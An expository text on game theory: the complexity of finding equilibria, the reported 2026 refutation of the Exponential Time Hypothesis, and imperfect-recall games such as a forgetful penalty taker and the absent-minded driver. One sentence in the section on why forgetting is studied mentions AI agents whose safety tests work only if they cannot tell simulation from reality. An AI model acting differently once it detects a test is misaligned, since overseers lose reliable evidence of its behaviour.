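PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding an exact equilibrium, follows a line of this kind. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it in the same way. Work in the 2000s by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and by Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, proved that finding a two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time method for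 it would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Nash turned a game into a continuous function whose fixed points are equilibria. The hardness proofs go the other way, turning a line into a function and the function into a game. In a construction that Rubinstein builds on, the line becomes a path through the centers of small cubes that fill a larger one. Far from the path, the function moves every point in the same direction, and it has fixed points only near the ends of lines. In Rubinstein's version of the next step, Alice and Bob each name a point. Alice wants hers to be close to Bob's, and Bob wants his to be close to f(x), where x is Alice's point. Both are satisfied only at a fixed point of f. If f(x) = 1 − x/2 on the interval [0, 1], both must name 2/3.

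Finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. Suppose we could translate every logical formula into a game whose equilibria reveal whether the formula can be made true. If a formula can't be made true, any equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of that. A problem in PPAD can therefore be NP-hard only if NP = coNP, meaning that such short proofs always exist, which most complexity theorists doubt.

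Games with three or more players can have equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer can only approximate. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) place the problem of approximating an equilibrium in a class called FIXPₐ, which covers the search for points near an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic, maxima and minima. Proper equilibrium is the refinement that removed the empty threat in the market-entry game, and they prove that finding one in a game tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. This is surprising because the definition ranks all of a player's pure strategies by how much they lose, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but their algorithm avoids listing them. They also prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard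 in a broader class of games, whose strategy sets can be any shape described by linear inequalities.

### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

Nash thought that analyzing games much more complex than his poker game might be feasible only with approximate methods. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Theorists usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that values of ε can be compared across games.

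If we round the equilibrium probabilities in the poker game to 0.31, 0.83, 0.04 and 0.64, player 2 can gain the most by switching strategies, but only about 0.006 chips a round. Payoffs range from −4 to 8 chips, so ε is about 0.0005 when we rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

An approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one. If each player's payoff from (b, β) in Nash's example of instability is lowered from 0 to −0.001, the only equilibrium is (a, α). But at (b, β) neither player can gain more than 0.001 by switching alone.

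Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-complete if ε must shrink in proportion to some power of 1/N, where N is the number of each player's pure strategies. But if ε is a fixed number such as 0.01, a simple algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta takes time at most N^(c log N) for some constant c.

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. It draws k pure strategies at random from each player's equilibrium mixture, and each player then chooses among her k draws with equal probability. For any single pure strategy, the chance that this sampling changes its expected payoff by more than a small amount falls exponentially as k grows. The change must be small for all N pure strategies of each player at once, and a k proportional to log N is large enough for some sample to achieve this. The players' sampled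 strategies then form an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm tries every possible pair of samples, about N²ᵏ of them, and checks each directly, so it doesn't need to know the exact equilibrium.

This running time is called quasi-polynomial. If the exponent were exactly log₂ N, a game with N = 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. For the same game, an N³-step algorithm would take about a billion steps, and a 2ᴺ-step algorithm would take about 10³⁰⁸.

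Rubinstein proved that the quasi-polynomial algorithm is close to the best possible, under an assumption he calls the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. The assumption is that solving End-of-a-Line with circuits of size n takes time at least 2^(n/(log n)ᶜ) for some constant c. He translated the circuits into a two-player game with N of about 2^√n, so n is about (log₂ N)² and 2ⁿ is about N^(log₂ N). For some fixed ε, a method much faster than the quasi-polynomial algorithm would therefore solve End-of-a-Line fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

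### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Rubinstein's assumption is modeled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 and which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a specified value, true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment meets all the conditions. With n variables, we can solve it by trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Under the ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero.

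In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and that a version in the proof language Lean confirms the result. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since given a self-contained 18-page proof. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)) for some constant c, up to a polynomial factor.

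The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, before multiplying by the constant. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it gives no speedup on any formula a computer could store.

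The refutation does not affect PPAD-completeness, because the proofs by Daskalakis, Chen and their colleagues are reductions between problems and hold however long 3-SAT takes to solve.

Some lower bounds for approximate equilibria did assume ETH. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used it in 2015 to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest possible total payoff takes quasi-polynomial time. Their bound can no longer rely on ETH, but as Fortnow notes of such results in general, this doesn't make it false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. An equivalent form of this hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any constant δ above zero, which is consistent with the new algorithms. The paper shows that many bounds based on ETH survive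 with slightly smaller exponents. By its rule, a translation from 3-SAT into games with N of about 2^√n, like the one Braverman and colleagues used, still rules out algorithms that take time N^((log N)^(1−δ)).

Rubinstein's bound concerns End-of-a-Line, so it needs a separate check. We can write the question "which string is another end of a line?" as a 3-SAT formula, with one variable for each gate in a few copies of the circuits. The number of variables is then proportional to n, so the new algorithm also solves End-of-a-Line in the time given above. This would refute a hypothesis that End-of-a-Line takes time 2^(cn). But it does not appear to refute Rubinstein's version, which allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n, because the new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of less than √(log n).

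The hypothesis would fail if someone improved the saving from √(log n) to more than any power of log n. Even then, Rubinstein's bound might hold, because its exponent, (log N)^(1−o(1)), leaves some slack. The proof would break only if an algorithm could solve End-of-a-Line in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for some constant δ > 0, which is far faster than the October algorithms. Rubinstein had considered a refutation unlikely because algorithms that can only query the two circuits, without looking inside them, need exponentially many queries. The 3-SAT approach avoids that obstacle because it encodes every gate.

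Rubinstein also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis. In an n-player game, an algorithm that can learn the payoffs only by querying one table entry at a time needs at least 2^(cn) queries, for some constant c > 0, to find an ε-approximate equilibrium when ε is a small enough constant.

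## A forgetful penalty taker: a finite game with no equilibrium in behavior strategies

Every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the players have perfect recall, it also has one in behavior strategies, where each player randomizes separately at each information set. Without perfect recall, an equilibrium in behavior strategies may not exist. Wichardt (2008) gives an example in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*.

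### A penalty in two decisions

A soccer player picks a side before the referee blows the whistle and picks again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. If the two choices agree, the ball goes to that side of the goal. If they differ, it goes wide. The goalkeeper dives left or right without seeing her choices. The kicker gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise, and the game is zero-sum.

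```
                       Shooter
                     /         \
                   L             R
                  /               \
           Shooter - - - - - - - - Shooter
           /     \                 /     \
          L       R               L       R
         /         \             /         \
      Keeper       -1           -1        Keeper
      /    \                              /    \
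     L      R                            L      R
    /        \                          /        \
  -1          3                        3         -1
```

The numbers are the shooter's payoffs. The dashed line joins the nodes of her second information set, and the keeper's two nodes also form one information set.

Let the shooter choose L with probability a at her first move and b at her second, and let the keeper dive left with probability t. She scores with probability

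ab(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − b)t,

and her expected payoff is 4 times this probability, minus 1. No value of t can be part of an equilibrium in behavior strategies.

- **t below 1/2.** Choosing L twice scores with probability 1 − t, which is more than 1/2. Choosing R twice scores with probability t, which is less, and a wide shot never scores. Her only best reply is therefore L both times. But then the keeper should always dive left, so t would be 1.
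- **t above 1/2.** The same argument with the sides exchanged gives t = 0.
- **t equal to 1/2.** LL and RR each score half the time. Any other behavior strategy sometimes sends the ball wide and scores less often. She must therefore play LL or RR for certain, and the keeper should then always dive to that side, so t would be 1 or 0.

The same argument rules out an equilibrium in behavior strategies whenever the payoff from a wide shot is less than 1, which is the penalty taker's average payoff from LL against a keeper who tosses a coin. If a wide shot gives her exactly 1, the players are in equilibrium when they toss a coin at every move. If it gives her more than 1, she can miss on purpose.

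We can also see that the game has no equilibrium by comparing what each player can guarantee. Whatever a and b are, the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) is at most 1/4, so the shooter can guarantee herself only 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0. The keeper can hold her to 1 by tossing a coin, but cannot hold her to less. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium, these two amounts are equal, as they are in matching pennies.

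Tewolde and colleagues also show that if the two amounts differ by Δ, every ε-approximate equilibrium has ε of at least Δ/2. Here Δ is 1, so whatever the two players do, at least one of them can gain 1/2 or more by switching strategies.

### Where Nash's proof breaks

Nash's first proof needs each player's set of best replies to be nonempty and convex and to have a closed graph. In the shoot-out only convexity fails. Against a keeper who tosses a coin, the shooter's payoff is

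4(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2).

This equals 1 at LL (a = b = 1) and at RR (a = b = 0). Halfway between them, at a = b = 1/2, it is 0 because half of her shots go wide. The set of best replies contains LL and RR but no point between them.

With perfect recall, we could replace the behavior strategies with outcome-equivalent mixed strategies, whose payoffs are linear, and the problem would disappear. The shooter's mixed strategies are the points of a tetrahedron with corners LL, LR, RL and RR. Her behavior strategies put weights ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b) on these corners, which gives a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. The surface contains LL and RR but not the point halfway between them, the equal mixture of LL and RR that she needs.

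Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, use a similar argument for a driver who is fleeing a policeman and cannot tell two highway exits apart. Her payoff is a strictly convex function of her probability of driving on, so randomizing is always worse for her than her best pure strategy. In pure strategies the game reduces to matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

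### Drawing one plan in advance

The shoot-out does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Nash's theorem requires. The table shows the shooter's payoffs.

| | Keeper: Left | Keeper: Right |
|---|---|---|
| LL | −1 | 3 |
| LR | −1 | −1 |
| RL | −1 | −1 |
| RR | 3 | −1 |

Suppose she tosses a coin before the game and plays LL on heads and RR on tails. The keeper also tosses a coin to decide which way to dive. LL and RR both earn her 1 and the other plans earn −1, so she can't gain by switching. The keeper saves half of her shots whichever way he dives, so he can't gain either. This is an equilibrium, and the value of the game to her is 1.

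Many writers on forgetful players reject this solution because a shooter who can remember her plan has not really forgotten her first move. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because these strategies imply a form of memory, and Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*.

As with the earlier forgetful player, the objection is weaker for a team whose members can toss a coin together beforehand. If two teammates made the shooter's two choices, the existence of an equilibrium would depend on whether they could agree on a secret plan.

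### Letting each move reply separately

Lambert and colleagues keep behavior strategies but change the definition of equilibrium. In a multiselves equilibrium, a player acts as if a separate agent chose for her at each information set. Each agent picks the best action at its own information set, taking the player's behavior at the others as given.

Lambert and colleagues proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium. The proof is short if no play meets an information set twice. We replace each player with agents, one for each of her information sets, who all receive her payoffs. Each agent moves at most once and so has no earlier move to forget, and Nash's theorem applies to the game among the agents. Games in which a play can return to the same information set need a more elaborate construction.

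The shoot-out then has three players, the keeper and the shooter's two agents. The first agent prefers L when b is above t, the second prefers L when a is above t, and the keeper prefers to dive left when a + b is above 1. Working through the cases gives three equilibria.

- Everyone tosses a coin, and the shooter's expected payoff is 0.
- The shooter always chooses L, and the keeper always dives left. Her payoff is −1.
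- The shooter always chooses R, and the keeper always dives right. Her payoff is again −1.

The last two are hard to accept as predictions. The keeper saves every shot, and neither agent can gain by switching alone, because the ball would then go wide. But the shooter would score every time if she switched both choices. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a player can lose arbitrarily much in this way. For example, RR is a multiselves equilibrium for the lone forgetful player who earned 2 for LL and 1 for RR, and it remains one if we raise the payoff for LL to a million.

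Lambert and colleagues accept that their concept suits only players who control just their current action. They place mixed strategies at the opposite extreme, where the player can plan fully. The shooter seems to fall between the two, since she can decide before the match to always shoot left but can't link two coin tosses.

Without perfect recall, refinements such as sequential equilibrium can fail to exist even in games that have a Nash equilibrium. In a longer version of the chase, the driver can surrender before she reaches the highway. If she flees, the policeman can ram her car, in which case both lose 1, or let her drive on into the original game, which has no equilibrium. The longer game has a Nash equilibrium in which she surrenders because he plans to ram her if she flees. This is an empty threat, like the incumbent's price war in the market-entry game. Sequential equilibrium rules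 out the threat, but then no equilibrium remains, because the players would reach the game that has none. Lambert and colleagues define multiselves versions of sequential and trembling-hand equilibrium that always exist and that agree with the original concepts when players have perfect recall.

### Forgetting only one's own actions

A-loss recall is a milder kind of forgetting, in which a player may forget what she did at some point but nothing else. A player has A-loss recall if, for any two nodes in one of her information sets, either her records at the two nodes are the same or they contain different actions at the same earlier information set.

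The shooter has A-loss recall because her possible records at the second move, "first set, L" and "first set, R", differ only in her own choice. The player who looks at a red or black card and then forgets its color does not have A-loss recall, because her possible records contain different information sets, and the deal determines which one she reaches.

A-loss recall therefore doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in behavior strategies. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives an exact test for two-player games without absentmindedness. Splitting every information set into parts whose nodes have the same record produces a game with perfect recall. The original game has an equilibrium in behavior strategies exactly when the new game has an equilibrium in which each player uses the same action probabilities in all parts of each original information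 set.

In the shoot-out, the split lets the shooter remember her first choice. To earn the value of 1, she must reach LL and RR with probability 1/2 each, so she must choose L after L and R after R. She therefore acts differently in the two parts, and the original game fails the test.

The test works because a pure plan specifies the player's own past actions. If her plan starts with L, she can work out that she chose L, so she has the same pure strategies with A-loss recall as with perfect recall, apart from outcome-equivalent ones. Because some pure strategy is always a best reply to given strategies of the others, this also lets an algorithm find a best reply in polynomial time. The same task is NP-hard for forgetful players in general.

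Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) showed in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall. Sometimes reordering the moves is enough. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob roll a three-sided die numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each then picks heads or tails, and they win if they match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice sees only whether the roll is 2, and Bob sees nothing.

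If Alice moves first, the team has forgotten what Alice knew about the die by the time Bob moves, so it lacks A-loss recall. But Alice and Bob can't see each other's coins, so we can let Bob move first. Alice then knows everything the team has learned except Bob's choice, and the team has A-loss recall. In either order, the team can win at most two times in three. In other games reordering isn't enough, and the equivalent game may be exponentially larger than the original.

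### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

Some games with forgetful players have equilibria in behavior strategies and others don't. Tewolde and colleagues proved that there is probably no quick way to tell them apart. Their proof combines the shoot-out with a zero-sum game G whose solution is hard to find.

1. The keeper first decides whether to leave or stay. If he leaves, both players get 0.
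2. If he stays, a coin toss determines whether the players play G or the shoot-out.

The whole game has an equilibrium exactly when the shooter can guarantee herself at least 0 in G. If she can, she can also guarantee 0 in the shoot-out, so the keeper can't gain by staying, and there is an equilibrium in which he leaves. If she can't, then whatever she plans, the keeper has a reply that wins him something in G and loses him nothing in the shoot-out, so in any equilibrium he would stay with positive probability. The players would then sometimes reach the shoot-out, where at least one of them can always gain by switching.

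To settle this, we must determine whether she has a strategy that works against *every* strategy of the keeper. Questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes some quick test?" make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Even for two-player zero-sum games without absentmindedness, distinguishing games that have an equilibrium from games that don't even have an approximate one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Čermák and colleagues proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard for zero-sum games with A-loss recall.

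Mixed equilibria always exist, but finding one is hard when both players forget. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* proves that this problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that gets instant answers to NP questions. Δ₂ᵖ lies between NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

Multiselves equilibria are easier to compute. Finding one approximately is PPAD-complete, like finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Tewolde and colleagues prove this with a version of Nash's map that computes gains separately at each information set and whose fixed points are the multiselves equilibria.

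### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In behavior strategies, each player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities, so mathematicians can apply their tools for maximizing polynomials. One such tool proves an upper bound by writing the gap below it as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. In the shoot-out against a coin-tossing keeper, for example,

1 − 4(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2) = 2(a − b)² + 2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b).

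Every term on the right is at least 0 when a and b are probabilities, so the shooter can't earn more than 1. The right side is 0 only at LL and RR, so these are her only best replies. A computer can search for such formulas with semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming. Allowing higher-degree terms gives sharper bounds.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use this technique to find an equilibrium in behavior strategies or prove that none exists. They take as candidates the strategy combinations that satisfy the calculus conditions for a maximum for every player, and test them against all deviations. For almost all games the procedure ends after finitely many steps, although the programs grow quickly as the degree rises. In the shoot-out, the candidates are the three multiselves equilibria, and all three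 fail. When everyone tosses coins, the shooter gains 1 by always shooting left, and when the keeper saves everything, the shooter gains 4 by switching sides.

Leon and colleagues use sums of squares to certify that a game is concave, meaning that each player's payoff is a concave function of her own probabilities. Rosen proved that every concave game has an equilibrium, but concavity is not necessary. Kuhn's three-card poker is not concave, because player 1's payoff contains products of his own probabilities, yet it has many equilibria in behavior strategies.

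*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on 61 problems with a single forgetful player. A commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy failed on all but tiny instances. Researchers can use regret matching or gradient descent on larger problems, though neither guarantees the best strategy. Regret matching, the rule behind counterfactual regret minimization, found multiselves equilibria often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and its payoffs were at least as high.

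For teams that can coordinate in advance, *Efficient representations* turns the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, to which all the standard methods apply. The new game can be exponentially larger, but a compressed version stays manageable when teammates' information differs little. If the tree has H nodes and at most b actions at each, the compressed version's size is at most proportional to H(b + 1)^(k+1), where k measures how much the player can forget. The paper, which appeared in May 2026, also argues that no algorithm can remove b from the factor that grows with k. That argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October (described with Nash's three-player poker), so it no longer rules out such an algorithm.

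### Why study players who forget

Imperfect recall is most often used to model teams. Bridge partners want the same result but can't see each other's cards, so we can treat them as one player who looks at North's hand, bids, forgets the hand, and then looks at South's. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) models the bidding this way. Each player receives a private signal, then in turn passes or bids higher than the last bid, and the auction is a zero-sum game between two forgetful partnerships. Because the bids are public, a partnership remembers its own actions but forgets the cards, so it lacks A-loss recall. Colluding poker players have the same structure, as do guards who protect a site together but can't talk to each other.

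Programmers also make poker programs forget on purpose. These programs solve simplified versions of poker that treat similar hands as identical. With perfect recall, every distinction drawn in an early betting round carries through all later rounds, even when it no longer matters. A program that forgets its earlier hands can use the same amount of memory to describe its current hand more precisely. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this kind of forgetting was a key component of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em.

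However, the smaller game may have no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Čermák and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimization keeps its guarantees if the program merges only positions with similar histories and payoffs that differ by a bounded amount, but they consider these restrictions rather strict.

Designers may also want a system to forget for legal or ethical reasons. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill without storing information about that person. Examples in their 2026 paper include a medical system that deletes what it learned about people it rejected as blood donors, and AI agents that undergo safety tests in simulation. Such a test is informative only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world, so it must not remember whether it has been in the same situation before.

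## The absent-minded driver: an information set met twice in one play

In the penalty shoot-out, the shooter forgets which side she picked but knows whether she is making her first or second choice. Piccione and Rubinstein invented a player who can't tell the first choice from the second.

A man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows before he sets out that when he comes to one, he won't be able to remember whether he has already passed the other.

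```
   first exit                 second exit
     Driver  --- Continue --->  Driver  --- Continue --->  1
       |                          |
      Exit                       Exit
       |                          |
       0                          4
```

The driver's two decision nodes belong to one information set, so he lacks perfect recall. Game theorists use the term "absentmindedness" for imperfect recall in which one play can pass through the same information set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that bad memory need not be the cause, since a driver might picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to work out that the exit he is at is the 17th.

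### Why tossing a coin at each exit helps

The driver has one information set with two actions, so he has two pure strategies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Neither gets him home, because he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. With a mixed strategy, he picks one of these two strategies at random at the bar, so he still never gets home and earns at most 1.

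With a behavior strategy, he draws again at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin earns him 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which earns 4/3.

The usual method of turning a behavior strategy into a mixed one, multiplying the probabilities at the different information sets, does not give an equivalent strategy here. The driver has only one information set, so "Continue" gets weight 2/3 and "Exit" gets 1/3. That mixture has an expected payoff of 2/3, half that of the behavior strategy. A behavior strategy cannot reproduce the mixture either, because the mixture sometimes ends at the first exit and sometimes at the motel, but never at home.

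Kuhn avoided these difficulties by requiring that no play meet an information set twice. John Isbell dropped the requirement in 1957 and showed why it matters. If a player is alone and no play meets any of her information sets twice, some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavior strategy. Each play uses the probabilities at an information set at most once, so her expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each set, and she can move all the probability to the best action at one set after another without lowering her payoff. But if some play does meet an information set twice, there are payoffs for which a behavior strategy beats every pure one. For example, let an end whose path uses two different actions at that set pay 1, and every other end 0. No pure strategy can reach the end that pays 1, but a behavior strategy can reach it with positive probability.

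According to Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022), Isbell also found a game that has no equilibrium in either mixed or behavior strategies. Nash's theorem still gives an equilibrium of the game's table, but a player may gain by switching to a behavior strategy, which the table does not include. Isbell's solution was to let a player draw a behavior strategy at random before play and then randomize again during play. Steve Alpern showed in 1988 that a player in a finite game never needs to mix more than a fixed number of behavior strategies. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has a trembling-hand equilibrium if players may use such mixtures.

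Many theorists still follow Kuhn's rule. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, for instance, assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, so they can tell a second visit from a first.

### A change of mind on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in what the driver would think of his plan once he was on the highway. Suppose first that he has no coin, so his best plan is to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving now would earn him 2 on average instead of 1, so he wants to leave. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew at the bar that he would come to an exit, and his preferences have not changed. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit for the same reason, he must be at the first exit now and should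 continue, but planning to continue gives him the same reason to leave as before.

A coin doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, then in nine typical trips he comes to the first exit nine times and to the second exit six times. At an exit, he therefore believes that it is the first with probability 9/15 = 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders, and asks with what probability p he should continue at this exit and at any later one. He expects 4p − 3p² if this is the first exit and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p if it is the second, which makes

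0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This expected payoff is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while his original plan gives 1.6. So he wants to halve his probability of continuing. But if he did this at both exits, he would earn an average of 1 per trip, no more than he would earn by never leaving the highway.

The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. He then believes that he is at the first exit with probability 9/13, and the same calculation gives 4/9 again. But the expected payoff of this plan, calculated at the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

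### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there is any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He also knows that he will reach the same conclusion at both exits. So he should ask whether his present choice is best, given that he follows his plan at the other exit.

Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

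- If he exits now, he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues and this is the first exit, he will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If this is the second exit, he gets 1. He therefore expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He can't gain by changing his present choice, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other probability passes this test. If he always continues at the other exit, it is better to leave now, and if he always leaves there, it is better to continue. A driver who can't randomize therefore has no plan that passes, as Wei Dai notes in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, although when planning at the bar that driver would still rather continue than exit.

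Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original paper, and proved that every optimal plan of a lone forgetful player passes it. The test resembles the multiselves equilibrium in the shoot-out, except that a separate self decides at each visit, not just at each information set. Piccione and Rubinstein accepted the calculation but not the claim that no other reasoning makes sense. Aumann and his colleagues thought that only wizardry could let the driver control his choice at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is just as mysterious for him to assume that changing his mind has no bearing on what he will do a few minutes later in identical circumstances.

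### Counting visits or counting trips

The plan is worth 4/3 at the bar, but the belief of 0.6 makes it worth 1.6 at an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for his trip before he left, but would refuse to sell it at that price at the first exit he came to.

Of the nine typical trips, three end at the first exit, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. The average over visits is higher, 24/15 = 1.6, because the six trips with a nonzero payoff all reach both exits and so are counted twice.

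*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, uses lottery tickets to show that such a shift can be harmless. A passenger cannot tell two intersections apart, and the car turns off at each with probability 1/2. At every intersection he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car turns off at neither. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, he believes he is at the first with probability 2/3, which raises his chance of winning to 1/3, so he buys. He is right to, because he makes $5 per trip on average. The ticket at the first intersection loses an average of $5, but half the time he also buys one at the second, where the average gain is $20.

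Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule that counts each trip once and splits its weight evenly between the exits it passes. Under this rule, the driver assigns probability (3 + 6/2)/9 = 2/3 to being at the first exit. They had no firm view about which rule is right, but they showed that this one can cost money. Suppose a player is equally likely to be sent down a road with one exit or a road with two, and he always continues. By this rule he believes at any exit that he is on the one-exit road with probability 1/2, so he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if he is and loses $1 if he isn't. If someone offers the bet at every exit, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time.

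Philosophers know this as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin to decide whether to wake her once or twice, and she forgets any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she must judge how likely it is that this is her only waking. "Thirders" count wakings and answer 1/3, while "halfers" count experiments and answer 1/2. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox depends on the thirder answer and disappears for halfers. If each trip counts once, a plan has the same expected payoff at an exit as at the bar, 4p − 3p², so the driver has no reason to change it.

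But Piccione and Rubinstein maintained that the paradox survives under either rule. The disagreement seems to be about how the driver uses his belief. They took the probability of being at each exit and then applied the coin's probabilities from there. A halfer can't consistently do both, because half of the weight he gives the first exit comes from trips that end there, although the coin makes him leave only one time in three. To avoid the paradox, he has to believe that if he is at the first exit, he is more likely to leave than his own coin implies. That is hard to accept, though thirders have to explain why the trip's expected value rises when the driver reaches an exit.

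### Redrawing the tree

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) argues that decision problems can and should be formulated so that no path meets an information set twice, which would restore Kuhn's rule. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. A coin toss decides which of them acts at the first exit, and the other acts at the second if play gets that far. Neither agent learns the result of the toss. Each has his own information set, with one node where he acts first and one where he acts second, so no play meets either set twice.

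In the only equilibrium of this game where both agents use the same strategy, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues comes first, so their expected payoff is 2, more than any strategy can give the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone at an exit would see himself as two independent people, either of whom might have been called first.

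*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) also distinguishes the driver's forgetfulness from the tree that Piccione and Rubinstein used to model it. It finds no contradiction in the story itself, even under a theory of trees that forbids a path from crossing an information set twice.

Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) objects that information sets don't fully describe what a player knows. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. Chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. He can stop and get 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets what he saw and has to guess the direction. After left, a correct guess gives him 3 and a wrong one −6. After right, a correct guess gives him 4 and a wrong one −2.

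The player's best plan is to stop if chance goes left, and to go on and guess "right" if chance goes right, which earns (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. But once chance has gone left, he would rather go on and guess "left", which earns 3 instead of 2. If he can change his plan at that point and remember the change, he can work out from his plan which way chance went, and he will guess correctly even though both guessing nodes lie in one information set. In the same way, a driver who changes his plan at the first exit and remembers the change at the second will know where he is. Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, describe Halpern's proposed remedy, which is to use the tree for the rules of the game and a separate model for what each player knows at each moment.

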